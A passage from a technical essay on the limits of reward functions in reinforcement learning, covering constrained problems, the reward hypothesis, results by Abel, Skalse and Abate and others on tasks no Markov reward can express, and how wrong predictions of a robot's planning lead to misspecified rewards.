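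A common way to solve such a problem is to put a price on each constraint. Suppose the robot should spend as much time as possible in A, provided that it spends at least half its time in B. The best possible share in A is then 0.5. Let λ, the Lagrange multiplier, be the price of time in B:

L = x(A) + λ · (x(B) − 0.5)

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary problem with a reward of 1 in A and λ in B, as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes for constrained problems in general. If λ is below 1, the robot stays in A and L is 1 − 0.5λ. If λ is above 1, it moves to B for good and L is 0.1 + 0.4λ. In the theory, the right λ is the one that makes the maximum L as small as possible. That is λ = 1, where L is 0.5, the best share in A that the constraint allows.

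So the multiplier weights the constraint correctly and gives the right value, but it doesn't determine the right behaviour. With λ = 1, both rooms earn 1 and all policies tie, including the one that never enters B. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If one player picks each move with probability 1/3, the other does equally well with any strategy, but must also randomise to avoid being exploited. Similarly, the robot has to pick the one tied policy that would still be right if λ could change in response.

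*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) deals with the tie in a second step. Its algorithm first finds the multiplier, then keeps all the policies that are optimal for that multiplier and extracts one that satisfies the constraints. The second step requires the constraints themselves, so a robot that receives only the combined reward can't carry it out.

Learning algorithms run into the same tie. Primal-dual methods alternate between adjusting the policy and adjusting the weight on each constraint (its Lagrange multiplier). In the patrol, when the robot spends too little time in B, the weight on B rises until the robot stays there. The weight then falls until the robot stays in A, and the cycle repeats. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) describes such oscillation as a known weakness of these methods. The usual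 guarantees apply to a mixture that picks one of the policies from training at random, and any single policy in the mixture may violate the constraints badly.

The remedy includes an entropy bonus, which breaks the tie by rewarding the robot for spreading its choices over several actions. Let τ be the weight of the bonus, and let each step earn 1 in A and λ in B. The value of going to a room next does not depend on the robot's current room, so the robot chooses its next room with the same probabilities from both rooms. The probability of B divided by that of A is e^(0.9(λ − 1)/τ). An equal split requires the robot to choose B with probability 5/9 and A with probability 4/9, which gives λ = 1 + 0.248τ.

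With τ = 0.1, the right reward setting is about 1.025. If the designer uses 1.03 instead, the share in A only drops to 0.49, whereas without the bonus the robot would move to B for good. A fixed reward can therefore produce an equal split if the robot also maximises an entropy bonus. This is consistent with the rule, which covers robots that maximise reward alone. The entropy bonus is not a reward on states and actions, because it depends on the robot's probabilities of choosing each action.

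### Rewards that change during learning

Another approach is to let the reward change while the robot learns. The human's goal can then be any convex function of the occupancy frequencies (one that curves upwards like a bowl), which the robot must minimize. For the equal split, a suitable function is (x(A) − 0.5)². Such a problem is called a convex Markov decision process, and an ordinary reward function is the special case in which the convex function is linear. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives two more examples of such goals, imitating another agent and exploring as evenly as possible.

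Training can proceed in rounds. In each round, the designer calculates the robot's average share of time in A over all earlier rounds and rewards time in the room that is behind. The robot then adopts the best policy for that reward. Suppose it stays in A in the first round. Its average share is 1, so the second reward favours B, which brings the average down to 0.55. B is still behind, so the third reward also favours B. The average drops to 0.4, and the fourth reward therefore favours A.

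After nine rounds the robot has stayed in A four times and moved to B five times, so its average share of time in A is (4 × 1 + 5 × 0.1)/9 = 0.5. None of the nine policies splits the time equally. To get a single policy that splits it equally, the designer averages the nine policies' occupancy frequencies and converts the result back into action probabilities, as with the solution of a linear program. Under the resulting policy, the robot leaves A with probability 1/9 at each step and never leaves B. This is one of the equal-split policies found earlier.

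The reward at each moment is an ordinary one that any standard planner can maximise. But the human has to supply the function that measures how far the robot is from an equal split, rather than a reward that captures the goal. Supplying that function is much the same as supplying the expectation.

### Half on average and half in every run

The policy that leaves A with probability 1/9 splits the time equally on average, but never in a single run. The robot spends a random number of steps T in A and then stays in B forever, so its share in A is 1 − 0.9ᵀ, which is never exactly 0.5. A run gives each room at least 40% only if T is between 5 and 8, which happens in about 23% of runs. The policy still satisfies both the 40% expectation and the exact one under Mechergui and Sreedharan's definitions, because occupancy frequencies are averages over all runs. If switching uses energy, this policy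 also splits the time equally with the least energy, so a robot that saves energy would follow it.

Santos and colleagues study goals that are scored on a single run rather than on the average over many runs. With an ordinary reward, this makes no difference to the expected score, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. With other goals it does, and they prove that a policy that remembers the past can then be strictly better than any policy that looks only at the present state. Their method has the robot track its occupancy so far and plan ahead from there.

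A robot with this kind of memory can split its time exactly equally in every run without randomness. It tracks the share of the remaining discounted time that it must still spend in A. When that share is above 0.9, it spends the next step in A, and otherwise in B. This keeps an equal split achievable at every step. After its first step in A, the robot spends seven steps in B before it returns. A reward of 1 for being in the correct room at each step guarantees this behaviour, if the reward can depend on the step number.

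In a domain without chance, however, a deterministic robot with finite memory eventually repeats a cycle of rooms, and at a discount factor of 0.9 no such pattern gives a share of exactly 0.5. To see why, count each step in A as 1 and each step in B as −1, so that an equal split requires a discounted sum of 0. Multiplying the sum by 1 − γᵐ, where m is the length of the cycle, gives a polynomial in γ with whole-number coefficients. For 9/10 to be a root, the leading coefficient would have to be a multiple of 10, but it is 1 or −1 if the cycle starts at once, and otherwise 2 or −2, provided that the part before the cycle is as short as possible. By the general rule, adding a finite memory to the state therefore doesn't produce a reward that guarantees an exact half.

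The difficulty disappears if the human accepts any share between 49% and 51%. For example, a robot that alternates but stays in B for one extra step on its third visit has a 50.2% share there, which is close enough. A state that counts the first few visits is then sufficient, and a fixed reward can guarantee the result.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* studies constraints on the expected utility of a run's total reward. Such constraints can limit how often a run falls short. They, too, generally require the robot to remember something about its rewards so far.

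### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári concludes that this is too limiting for problems with constraints, since one can turn a constrained problem into a linear program but generally not into an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states and actions. He still recommends that researchers focus on single-reward problems, because methods for solving them can be used as components in solving constrained ones. The price adjustments and the nine rounds of training both use single-reward methods in this way.

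In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises their answer, a Markov reward function can represent preferences over policies if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (the usual conditions for rational choice under risk) and a further condition on how they treat time.

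The expectation of an equal split violates one of these axioms, independence. Suppose a lottery at the start decides whether the robot stays in A forever, with probability 4/9, or moves to B for good, with probability 5/9. Neither outcome meets the expectation, but the lottery does, because its average share in A is 0.5. A human who has this expectation therefore prefers the lottery to both outcomes. No reward function can represent that preference, because the expected reward of a lottery always lies between those of its outcomes.

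A human who wants an equal split in every run has no such preference, because both outcomes of the lottery are useless to them. Their goal is consistent with independence, and the only obstacle to a reward function is the limit on how much of the past the state can record.

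## Tasks that no reward function can single out from other behaviour

The equal split failed because no deterministic policy delivers it. Abel and colleagues showed that reward functions can also fail for tasks that a deterministic robot carries out with ease. They consider three kinds of task that Alice might want to convey to Bob:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all other policies unacceptable
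- an ordering of policies, in which she can call some great, some good and some bad, and leave others unranked
- an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length (for example, she might want the robot to reach the goal safely within 30 steps, or else a halfway point within 20)

Each of these can convey more than which policy is best. For example, someone who names only the best route to a goal hasn't said whether standing still is better than driving into a fire.

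A reward function realises an ordering of policies if their values follow that order, and an ordering of trajectories if their total rewards do. It realises a set of acceptable policies if they are exactly the optimal deterministic policies. According to Theorem 4.1, for each of these three kinds of task, there is a task and an environment in which no reward function realises it, even if the reward may depend on the whole transition.

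### Two stations and two colours

The proof uses two states and two actions. For example, suppose a robot travels back and forth between a left and a right station. At each station it flashes a red or a green light, then moves to the other station whichever colour it flashed. The human wants to tell the stations apart by colour, so the robot should always use one colour on the left and the other on the right. Either assignment will do, so two of the four deterministic policies are acceptable.

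With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start on the left, the steps on the left have a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26, and those on the right have a weight of 4.74. A policy's value is therefore

V = 5.26 · (reward for its colour on the left) + 4.74 · (reward for its colour on the right)

The last two columns give the values under two possible reward functions.

| Left | Right | Acceptable? | 1 for red on the left and for green on the right | 1 for every flash |
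|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Green | Red | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Red | Red | No | 5.26 | 10 |
| Green | Green | No | 4.74 | 10 |

No other numbers work either. The two acceptable policies together use each colour once at each station, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore always have the same combined value, so if both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones must be optimal too. Abel and colleagues add that letting Alice also choose the transition function or the discount factor doesn't help.

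They also try a looser requirement, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. This helps with some tasks, such as one where only green at both stations is unacceptable. A reward of 1 for every red flash then gives the three acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the unacceptable one 0. If the three had to be equal, the fourth would have the same value too. The looser requirement doesn't help with the original task, because the two acceptable policies have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both have higher values than both of the others.

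*The syntax and semantics of goals* restates the theorem too strongly, claiming that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no reward can express. An environment with one state and two actions is a counterexample. The reward can be higher for either action or equal for both, and these three options express every possible set of acceptable policies.

### A menu of actions for each state

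Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show when a reward can make every policy in a set optimal and no others. This is possible if and only if each state has a menu of allowed actions and the set consists of all the policies that choose only from these menus. (This assumes that the robot can find itself in any state, whatever its policy.) A reward of 0 for actions on the menu and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, the optimal policies for any reward form such a set, because an action that is optimal in a state remains optimal whichever optimal policy the robot follows elsewhere. At the two stations, both colours would have to be on both menus, so the robot could choose red twice.

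Both papers use the example of a robot on a grid that may go in any direction but must always keep to the same one. If all four directions are optimal in every cell, zigzagging is optimal too. Neither paper mentions that this result depends on where the robot starts. Suppose it always starts in the same cell in the middle. It gets a reward of 1 for each step directly away from that cell along its row or column, including pushing against the wall at the end, and 0 for anything else. It can then get 1 at every step only by going straight, so every optimal policy does that.

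This reward still fails Abel and colleagues' definition, but only because a policy also specifies what the robot would do in cells it never enters. An expectation set does not distinguish between policies that differ only in those cells. If the robot may start in any cell, those differences affect what it does, so the reward does fail to single out the intended behaviour.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

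Abel and colleagues' algorithm for several environments extends one for a single environment. Both look for rewards that satisfy a list of linear constraints with a margin ε greater than 0. The constraints require all acceptable policies to have the same value and every policy on the "fringe" to be worth at least ε less. The fringe consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. The linear program maximises ε with fixed bounds on the rewards, because otherwise scaling up any solution with a positive ε would increase ε without limit. If the largest possible ε is 0, no reward function realises the task.

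The fringe is enough because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. If this path of changes starts at an unacceptable policy and ends at an acceptable one, it crosses the fringe, so the starting policy is worth no more than some fringe policy. The path can't end at an unacceptable policy, because a path to that policy from an acceptable one would lower the value when it crossed the fringe.

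In the two-station example, the fringe consists of the two policies that use one colour throughout. Each must be worth at least ε less than an acceptable policy. The two fringe policies have the same combined value as the two acceptable ones, so adding the constraints gives 2ε ≤ 0. This is impossible because ε is positive, so the algorithm reports that no reward function exists.

With S states and A actions, each acceptable policy has S(A − 1) neighbours, which keeps the linear program small. Abel and colleagues give a bound of A per acceptable policy, which omits the number of states, but the running time is polynomial with either count.

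The efficiency depends on allowing rewards to take any value. If every reward has to be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward function satisfies a list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard. The proof encodes a logic problem by turning each yes-or-no variable into a pair of end states and using the comparisons to force exactly one state in each pair to have a reward of 1.

### How many tasks fail

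To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point. The environments usually had four states and three actions, with random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much these policies differed. In nearly all cases, there were some tasks that no reward could realise. The share of tasks that a reward could realise fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became more different. A reward could realise clearly more tasks under the looser requirement, which lets acceptable policies differ in value.

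The usual environment has four states and three actions, which give 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs of them. A reward can realise a pair only if the two policies differ in a single state, since otherwise combining their actions gives a third optimal policy. Each policy differs from eight others in a single state, so 324 pairs, exactly a tenth, meet this condition. If an acceptable policy never reaches some state, changing its action there doesn't affect its value, so the share that a reward can realise may be lower. The same upper limit holds under the looser requirement, so any gap between the two requirements must come from sets of more than two policies. Abel and colleagues give two as the usual set size, but they also describe drawing the size at random.

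Counting sets of all sizes, a reward function can single out only a tiny share of the possible sets of policies. With four states and three actions in each, there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, which form about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets. The optimal actions in each state can be any of the seven non-empty subsets of the three actions, so if every policy reaches every state, a reward can single out 7⁴ = 2,401 of those sets.

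These numbers are a poor guide to the tasks people have in mind, because nobody picks acceptable policies at random. For example, "stay out of the puddle" is a menu if the robot can always see the puddle before stepping in it. The colour task fails because the right action at one station depends on what the robot does at the other, and ordinary requests can involve the same kind of dependence.

In a further experiment, Abel and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that their algorithm had designed. The agent moved on a small grid with a goal and a fire, and slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Under the two acceptable policies, which were very cautious, the agent steered at right angles to the route when it was next to the fire and relied on slipping to make progress. With the designed reward, the agent soon learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of 1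 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

### A weaker demand on the reward

The colour task is easy by the weaker standard of an expectation set, which does not require every acceptable policy to be optimal. A reward of 1 for red on the left and 1 for green on the right has a single optimal policy, which is acceptable.

Strictly speaking, the human could not write the colour task as an expectation set, because the robot spends the same share of time at each station under all four policies. Limits on state-action pairs would solve this by letting the human require red on between 40% and 60% of steps. That would allow the two acceptable policies, which use red on 52.6% and 47.4% of steps when weighted by the discount, and rule out the other two, which use it on all steps or none.

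The weaker standard has a drawback: the reward can misrank the other policies. To the human, green on the left and red on the right is as good as the reverse, but its value under the reward is 0, lower than that of either unacceptable policy. This is harmless if the robot finds the optimal policy, but a robot that learns by trial and error may instead settle for red at both stations, which has a value of 5.26.

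Skalse and Abate therefore define a task as an ordering of all policies, including stochastic ones. They argue that in a complex environment a robot will rarely find the best policy, so the reward has to rank the policies the robot might find instead.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate apply this demanding standard to three classes of tasks.

In multi-objective tasks, the robot has several reward functions and a rule for ranking policies by their expected totals. It can be proved that a single reward function can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the totals. Suppose a robot can either deliver mail or water plants at each step, earning a reward of 1 for that job, and the human judges it by the lower of the two expected totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, always delivering mail gives totals of 10 and 0, always watering gives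 0 and 10, and tossing a fair coin at each step gives 5 and 5. The human prefers the coin to either job alone, but any weighted sum puts the coin's value halfway between the other two, so no single reward function can rank it above both.

The rule compares expected totals, so choosing by coin toss at each step is as good as any policy with memory. Skalse and Abate explain such cases by saying that the best choice may depend on what the robot has already collected, but that dependence isn't necessary here.

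They also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no single reward reproduces the full ranking given by a lexicographic rule, which ranks policies by the total of one reward and uses the next only to break ties. In a fixed, finite domain, however, a large enough weight on the first reward still gives the right optimal policies, just as a large enough penalty kept the robot out of the pit.

Risk-sensitive tasks involve preferring safer gambles. Someone might prefer a sure total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total.

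A reward function can't do the same in general. Suppose each step scores 0 or 1 points, the discount factor is 0.9, and a run's value is the square root of its discounted total. A run that scores no points has a value of 0, so the reward for a step without a point must be 0. A run that scores a point at every step has a discounted total of 10 and a value of √10, so the reward for each scoring step must be √10/10, or about 0.316. But a run that scores only at the first step should have a value of 1, and this reward function gives it only 0.316.

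Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then the total reward under one is a positive multiple of the total under the other, plus a constant. The two reward functions therefore lead to the same choices between gambles.

They leave open whether this particular limit on the discount factor is necessary, but some limit is. With a discount factor of 0.1 and rewards of 0, 0.5 or 1, the first step at which two runs differ decides which has the higher total, because all later steps together carry about a ninth of that step's weight. Raising the middle reward to 0.6 leaves the ranking of the runs unchanged, but a sure middle reward is now worth more than an even chance of 0 or 1, whereas before they were worth the same.

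The theorem also covers runs that a particular environment may not allow. In an environment where the robot receives only one payment, always at the same step, the designer can replace the payment with its square root. Skalse and Abate object that this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not work in a different one.

Modal tasks concern what the robot could do as well as what it does, such as "always remain able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks policies exactly as a modal task does. For example, the designer can list the states from which the robot can't return to the start and penalise them. But no single reward function works in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

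They suggest that modal instructions could make robots safer when a simulator is imperfect. A robot that has learned to stay away from states close to danger has some margin of safety if the simulator understated the risk.

### Remaining able to return to the charger

An expectation set has the same difficulty with modal tasks. Suppose a robot may inspect the cellar, but the human wants it always to be able to return to its charger. In a single known domain, the human can require zero time in every state from which the robot can't get back, but those states differ between domains. If the human wrongly believes that the robot can climb the cellar stairs, the cellar is a trap in the robot domain but not in the human domain. An expectation set that doesn't limit time in the cellar allows the robot to get trapped, and one that forbids the cellar rules out behaviour that the human finds acceptable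 in the human domain.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's claim that expectations carry over from the human's model to the robot's therefore fails for wishes of this kind, because the list of states doesn't carry over even though the wish does. The human could instead require the robot to spend at least 10% of its time at the charger, which means the same in both domains. But then the robot would have to return to the charger, when the human only wanted it to be able to.

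Skalse and Abate sketch a method that keeps the original requirement. While learning its main task, the robot also learns how well it could do at the separate task of returning to the start. It then scales down its reward for entering any state from which it would do badly at returning. They have not implemented the method.

Expectation sets can't fully express the other two classes either. They can require several totals to reach given thresholds, but they can't rank the policies that meet those thresholds. Because their limits apply to averages over many runs, they can't distinguish a guaranteed total from a gamble with the same average, unless the state records how much the robot has collected.

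### Letting the state remember the past

As with the hub, recording more of the past in the state removes many of these failures. Suppose the state at the two stations also records the last colour flashed. The two states become five: one for each combination of station and colour, and one for the start, before the robot has flashed. A reward of 1 for each change of colour makes both acceptable assignments worth 9, and a robot that ever repeats a colour gets less. Abel, Barreto and colleagues proposed this kind of repair in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the reward-design algorithm as a test. If the algorithm finds no reward, the state may lack something that the task needs.

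The number of states depends on what the robot has to remember. Recording the last direction it moved on a grid of 100 cells gives 500 states, because each cell is paired with one of four directions or a value for not having moved yet. Recording which of 20 places the robot has visited multiplies the number of states by 2²⁰, or more than a million. With four states and three actions, there are about 62 billion possible histories of ten steps, so recording the full history is rarely practical.

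Often a short summary of the history is enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes an office agent that must complete three sub-tasks in a fixed order, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The state only has to record how many sub-tasks are complete, which multiplies the number of states by four. A reward machine, a small automaton that follows events and outputs rewards, can keep this count. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that it supplies just enough memory for standard learning algorithms to work. The stochastic version can also represent noisy rewards, which the original can't because it outputs fixed numbers. In an earlier method, *Rewarding Behaviors*, the designer describes the rewarded histories in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and an algorithm adds the necessary states.

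Memory can also help an agent reduce risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the human scores each policy by its average total minus more than twice its variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first number.

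Memory doesn't help with the charger, because a record of where the robot has been doesn't show whether it can get back.

### When a reward function is enough

The five conditions that Bowling and colleagues give for a reward function to suffice apply to preferences between probability distributions over histories, independent of any environment. The reward may depend only on the latest observation and action, and the discount factor may vary from step to step. The conditions are:

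- **Completeness:** the human prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** preferences don't go round in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two prospects multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

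In terms of the utility u, the last condition is

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

The colour task violates this condition. Let A be a green flash on the right and B a red flash on the right. The human prefers A after red on the left, and B after green on the left. Whatever they think of A and B on their own, one of these first steps either reverses their preference or creates one where they were indifferent, and multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't do either.

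If a goal satisfies only the first four conditions, a reward that depends on the whole history can still represent it. The reward at each step is how much that step changes the utility of the robot's history so far. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

Their result also matters when humans have false beliefs. Since the goal doesn't refer to an environment, a reward that represents it ranks policies correctly in both the human and robot domains, so the conflict behind Theorem 1 of *Expectation Alignment* can't arise. That conflict could arise in the example of the hub between the two checkpoints because the goal of visiting both violates the condition on time. The value of a trip to C2 depends on where the robot has already been.

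Not everyone will accept the other conditions as requirements of reason. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose values are incomparable or incommensurable. Bowling and colleagues note that some philosophers consider the virtues of justice and mercy incomparable, which would violate completeness.

### Safety before everything else

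A human who accepts no avoidable risk violates continuity, which is why no fixed penalty for the pit worked in every domain. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study such preferences in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Their "Safety First" axiom makes any prospect with a positive chance of an unsafe outcome worse than every safe prospect. Under this axiom and the other usual conditions, a reward needs two numbers. The robot compares policies by the first number, which measures safety, and uses the second only to break ties.

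In their example, some moves carry a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome. The robot takes the safer route even when that means giving up a high reward, and it pursues the higher reward only where the risks are equal. In the earlier example, it would take the safe detour round the pit however small the risk of the short cut, and the human would not need to know that risk to write the reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues show that optimal policies for such rewards, unlike those for constrained problems, keep many useful properties of optimal policies for ordinary rewards. The robot needs a planner that can handle two-part rewards, and the human must want safety to come first, however small the risk. If leaving the charger carries a one-in-a-million chance of an accident and staying carries none, the robot will never leave.

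## A human who predicts the robot's choices wrongly

A reward can also fail when the human knows the domain perfectly and wants something that a simple reward could guarantee. The mistake must then be in the planning function, which is the human's idea of which policies the robot might choose.

### Leaving out an optimal policy

If the human and robot domains are the same, a human-sufficient reward can be misspecified only if the human fails to anticipate an optimal policy. Under such a reward, every policy the human anticipates meets the expectations in the human domain. If those policies include all the optimal ones, every optimal policy also meets the expectations in the robot domain, because the two domains are the same.

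A sensible person can make this mistake. Suppose the human in the hall example knows where the puddle is and writes the plain door reward, under which both routes are equally good. The reward looks right to them because they assume the robot will go round the puddle, as a person would, but it is misspecified. A human who allowed for both routes would have noticed the problem and added a penalty.

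Anticipating too many policies is safer than anticipating too few. Each extra policy must also meet the expectations, so fewer rewards look right, but those that do still work. When the human anticipates fewer policies, more rewards look right, and a human who anticipates none accepts even a reward for standing in the puddle.

### A near prize and a far prize

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One path leads to a prize in one step, and the other leads to a second prize in five. Taking either prize ends the run. The human wants the robot to take the near prize but has set the rewards at 1 for the near prize and 10 for the far one, perhaps because the robot will sometimes start next to the far prize. The human thinks the robot looks only two steps ahead. Such a robot would see a reward of 1 on one path and nothing on the other, so it would take the near prize.

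The real robot plans all the way to the far prize. With a discount factor of 0.9, the near prize is worth 0.9 and the far prize is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9, so the robot goes to the far one. The reward is human-sufficient and misspecified, even though the human is right about the fork, the corridor and the prizes.

Lowering the far prize from 10 to 1.5 is enough to give a better reward. The robot then goes near, because it does so whenever the near prize is more than 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 times the far prize. The human would accept this reward too, since they think the far prize makes no difference.

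The table shows what happens under other predictions. Here n and f are the rewards for the near and far prizes, both positive.

| What the human expects the robot to do | Rewards that look right to the human | Which of these work |
|---|---|---|
| Follow any optimal policy | n > 0.66f | All |
| Look two steps ahead | All | Those with n > 0.66f |
| Go near whatever the rewards are | All | Those with n > 0.66f |
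| No idea | All | Those with n > 0.66f |
| Treat the rewards as costs and minimise them | n < 0.66f | None |
| Go far whatever the rewards are | None | – |

A human who mistakes rewards for costs has the same problem as the one who had the switches reversed. Any reward function that looks right to them makes the robot behave wrongly, so a false prediction alone can make reward design impossible. Theorem 1 of *Expectation Alignment* doesn't cover this case, because the human in that theorem anticipates only policies that are optimal in the human domain.

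Underestimating how far the robot looks ahead never has this effect if the domains agree, some deterministic policy d meets the expectations, and the reward may depend on the state and action. The human can then use the reward from the proof of the general rule, which gives 1 for each action that d prescribes. A robot follows d to collect this reward whether it looks one step ahead or a hundred, so the reward is human-sufficient and works however short-sighted the human believes the robot to be.

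The distinction between a wrong prediction and a wrong domain is partly a matter of definition. The human might believe that the robot has a discount factor of 0.5 instead of a two-step limit. The near prize would then be worth 0.5 and the far one 0.31, so the human would make the same prediction at the fork. But the discount factor is part of the domain, so under the definitions this human would be wrong about the domain and right about how the robot plans.

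Mechergui and Sreedharan remark that people may credit a robot with less ability than it has, but they set this possibility aside.

### A robot that makes random mistakes

In an appendix, they consider the noisy-rational model, a common way to describe imperfect decision-makers. It makes better policies more likely but rules none out:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · V(π))

V(π) is the value of policy π from the starting state, and β controls how strongly the probabilities favor policies with higher value. If β is 0, all policies are equally likely. When β is large, the best policies have nearly all the probability.

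Since every policy has some probability of being chosen, a human who considers every possible choice has to consider every policy. A reward is then human-sufficient only if all policies meet the expectations, and in that case the human hardly needs a reward. In all other cases, the human has to accept less than full certainty that the chosen policy will meet the expectations.

With only two policies, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(β · gap), where the gap is the difference in value. For 99% confidence, the odds must be 99 to 1, which requires a gap of ln 99 / β, or about 4.6/β. At the fork, with β = 1 and a far prize of 10, the human would want a near prize of at least 11.7, although an optimal robot would choose the near prize if it were worth anything above 6.6. A human who thinks the robot is unreliable therefore exaggerates the rewards, which does no harm if the robot is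 in fact optimal.

When a robot has many policies to choose from, a human can be more than 99% sure that it will choose an acceptable one and still be wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot has 1,000 acceptable policies of equal value and one forbidden short cut whose value is higher by 2/β. The human gives the short cut a probability of e²/(1000 + e²), or about 0.7%, but an optimal robot always takes it.

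### A cut-off for each policy

Mechergui and Sreedharan have the planning function return each policy whose individual probability is above a cut-off p. A policy's probability rises with its value, so the cut-off amounts to a minimum value, which they add to their linear programs as a constraint.

If any policy passes the cut-off, all the optimal ones do, because they are the most likely. By the earlier argument, a human-sufficient reward then works whenever the domains agree. The danger is that the cut-off may be too high for any policy to pass. In the warehouse, a cut-off of 1% excludes the short cut, which has a probability of 0.7%, and the 1,000 acceptable policies, which have a probability of about 0.1% each. The human then anticipates no policies, so every reward counts as human-sufficient.

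This gets worse as the number of policies grows. A domain with 20 states and 4 actions has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹². Suppose one policy is better than the rest, which are all equally good. It must be better by about 23/β for the human to give it a probability of 1%. If it is slightly better than that, its probability is 2%, and it is the only policy on the list. If it also meets the expectations and the others don't, the reward is human-sufficient, even though the human thinks there is a 98% chance that the robot will do something wrong.

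Sometimes no lead is large enough. If the best route visits only five of the 20 states, the robot's actions in the other 15 make no difference, and 4¹⁵ policies (about a billion) follow that route. They all have the same value, so none can have a probability above one in a billion, however large β is. The human could avoid this by counting policies that behave identically as one. It would be simpler to set the minimum value at a fixed distance below the best possible value. The list then always includes the optimal policies, and the linear programs hardly change.

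The appendix also differs from Definition 3 in describing a human who picks a policy imperfectly, whereas the definition's planning function is the human's prediction of what the robot will pick. This changes what the algorithm can infer from the reward. In the appendix, a state may be forbidden if at least one sufficiently likely policy avoids it. Under the original definitions, every policy the human anticipates must avoid the forbidden states, so the algorithm could conclude that a state is not forbidden if any of those policies enters it. The appendix's rule never wrongly excludes a forbidden state, but it leaves more states for the robot to ask about.

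### How far ahead people plan

The two-step robot is hypothetical, but people do have limits on how far they can follow a plan, their own or someone else's. Almost anyone would notice a prize at the end of a corridor with no branches, but planning gets difficult when every step branches.

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a board game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. They fitted a model that searches a tree of possible moves, and took as planning depth the length of the best line of play in that tree. The best fit to individual players had a depth of 4 to 6 moves. That is more than earlier studies had found and more than the players themselves reported. The researchers warn that the later moves in such a plan are only loosely worked out, and that their model often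 goes on searching after its choice is settled, so the figure may be too high.

Planning depth also increased with practice, by about a quarter of a move per session for 30 players over five sessions. In a separate experiment, people planned deeper when they had more time for each move.

First-time players seem to look fewer steps ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play unfamiliar board games once each. A model that looks one step ahead and checks whether a move helps the player or blocks the opponent predicted their moves better than both random choice and a model that searches about five steps deep.

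A second experiment in the same study comes closer to a planning function. Another 314 people watched recordings of these games and judged where the player should move next. The one-step model again matched their answers better than the deeper one. This suggests that people also look only a few steps ahead when they imagine other players' choices, at least in a new game. However, the players in the recordings were human, and judging where a player should move is not quite the same as predicting where they will move. The deeper model also used a more sophisticated method to evaluate positions, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

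Building a single planning depth from these studies into a planning function would be a mistake. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* notes that planning depth has no single definition. It counts the gems a person plans to collect on a grid, while van Opheusden and colleagues count moves. In *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making*, older adults planned about 0.3 fewer steps ahead than younger ones, but nearly everyone planned further when the task allowed more steps.

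People also differ in what they learn. He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, analysed an experiment in which one unfamiliar planning strategy suited every task. Fewer than 1% of participants used it on the first trial, and about 29% did after 120 trials. A planning function fitted to a newcomer would soon become inaccurate for some people but stay accurate for others.

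### Whether behaviour can reveal how someone plans

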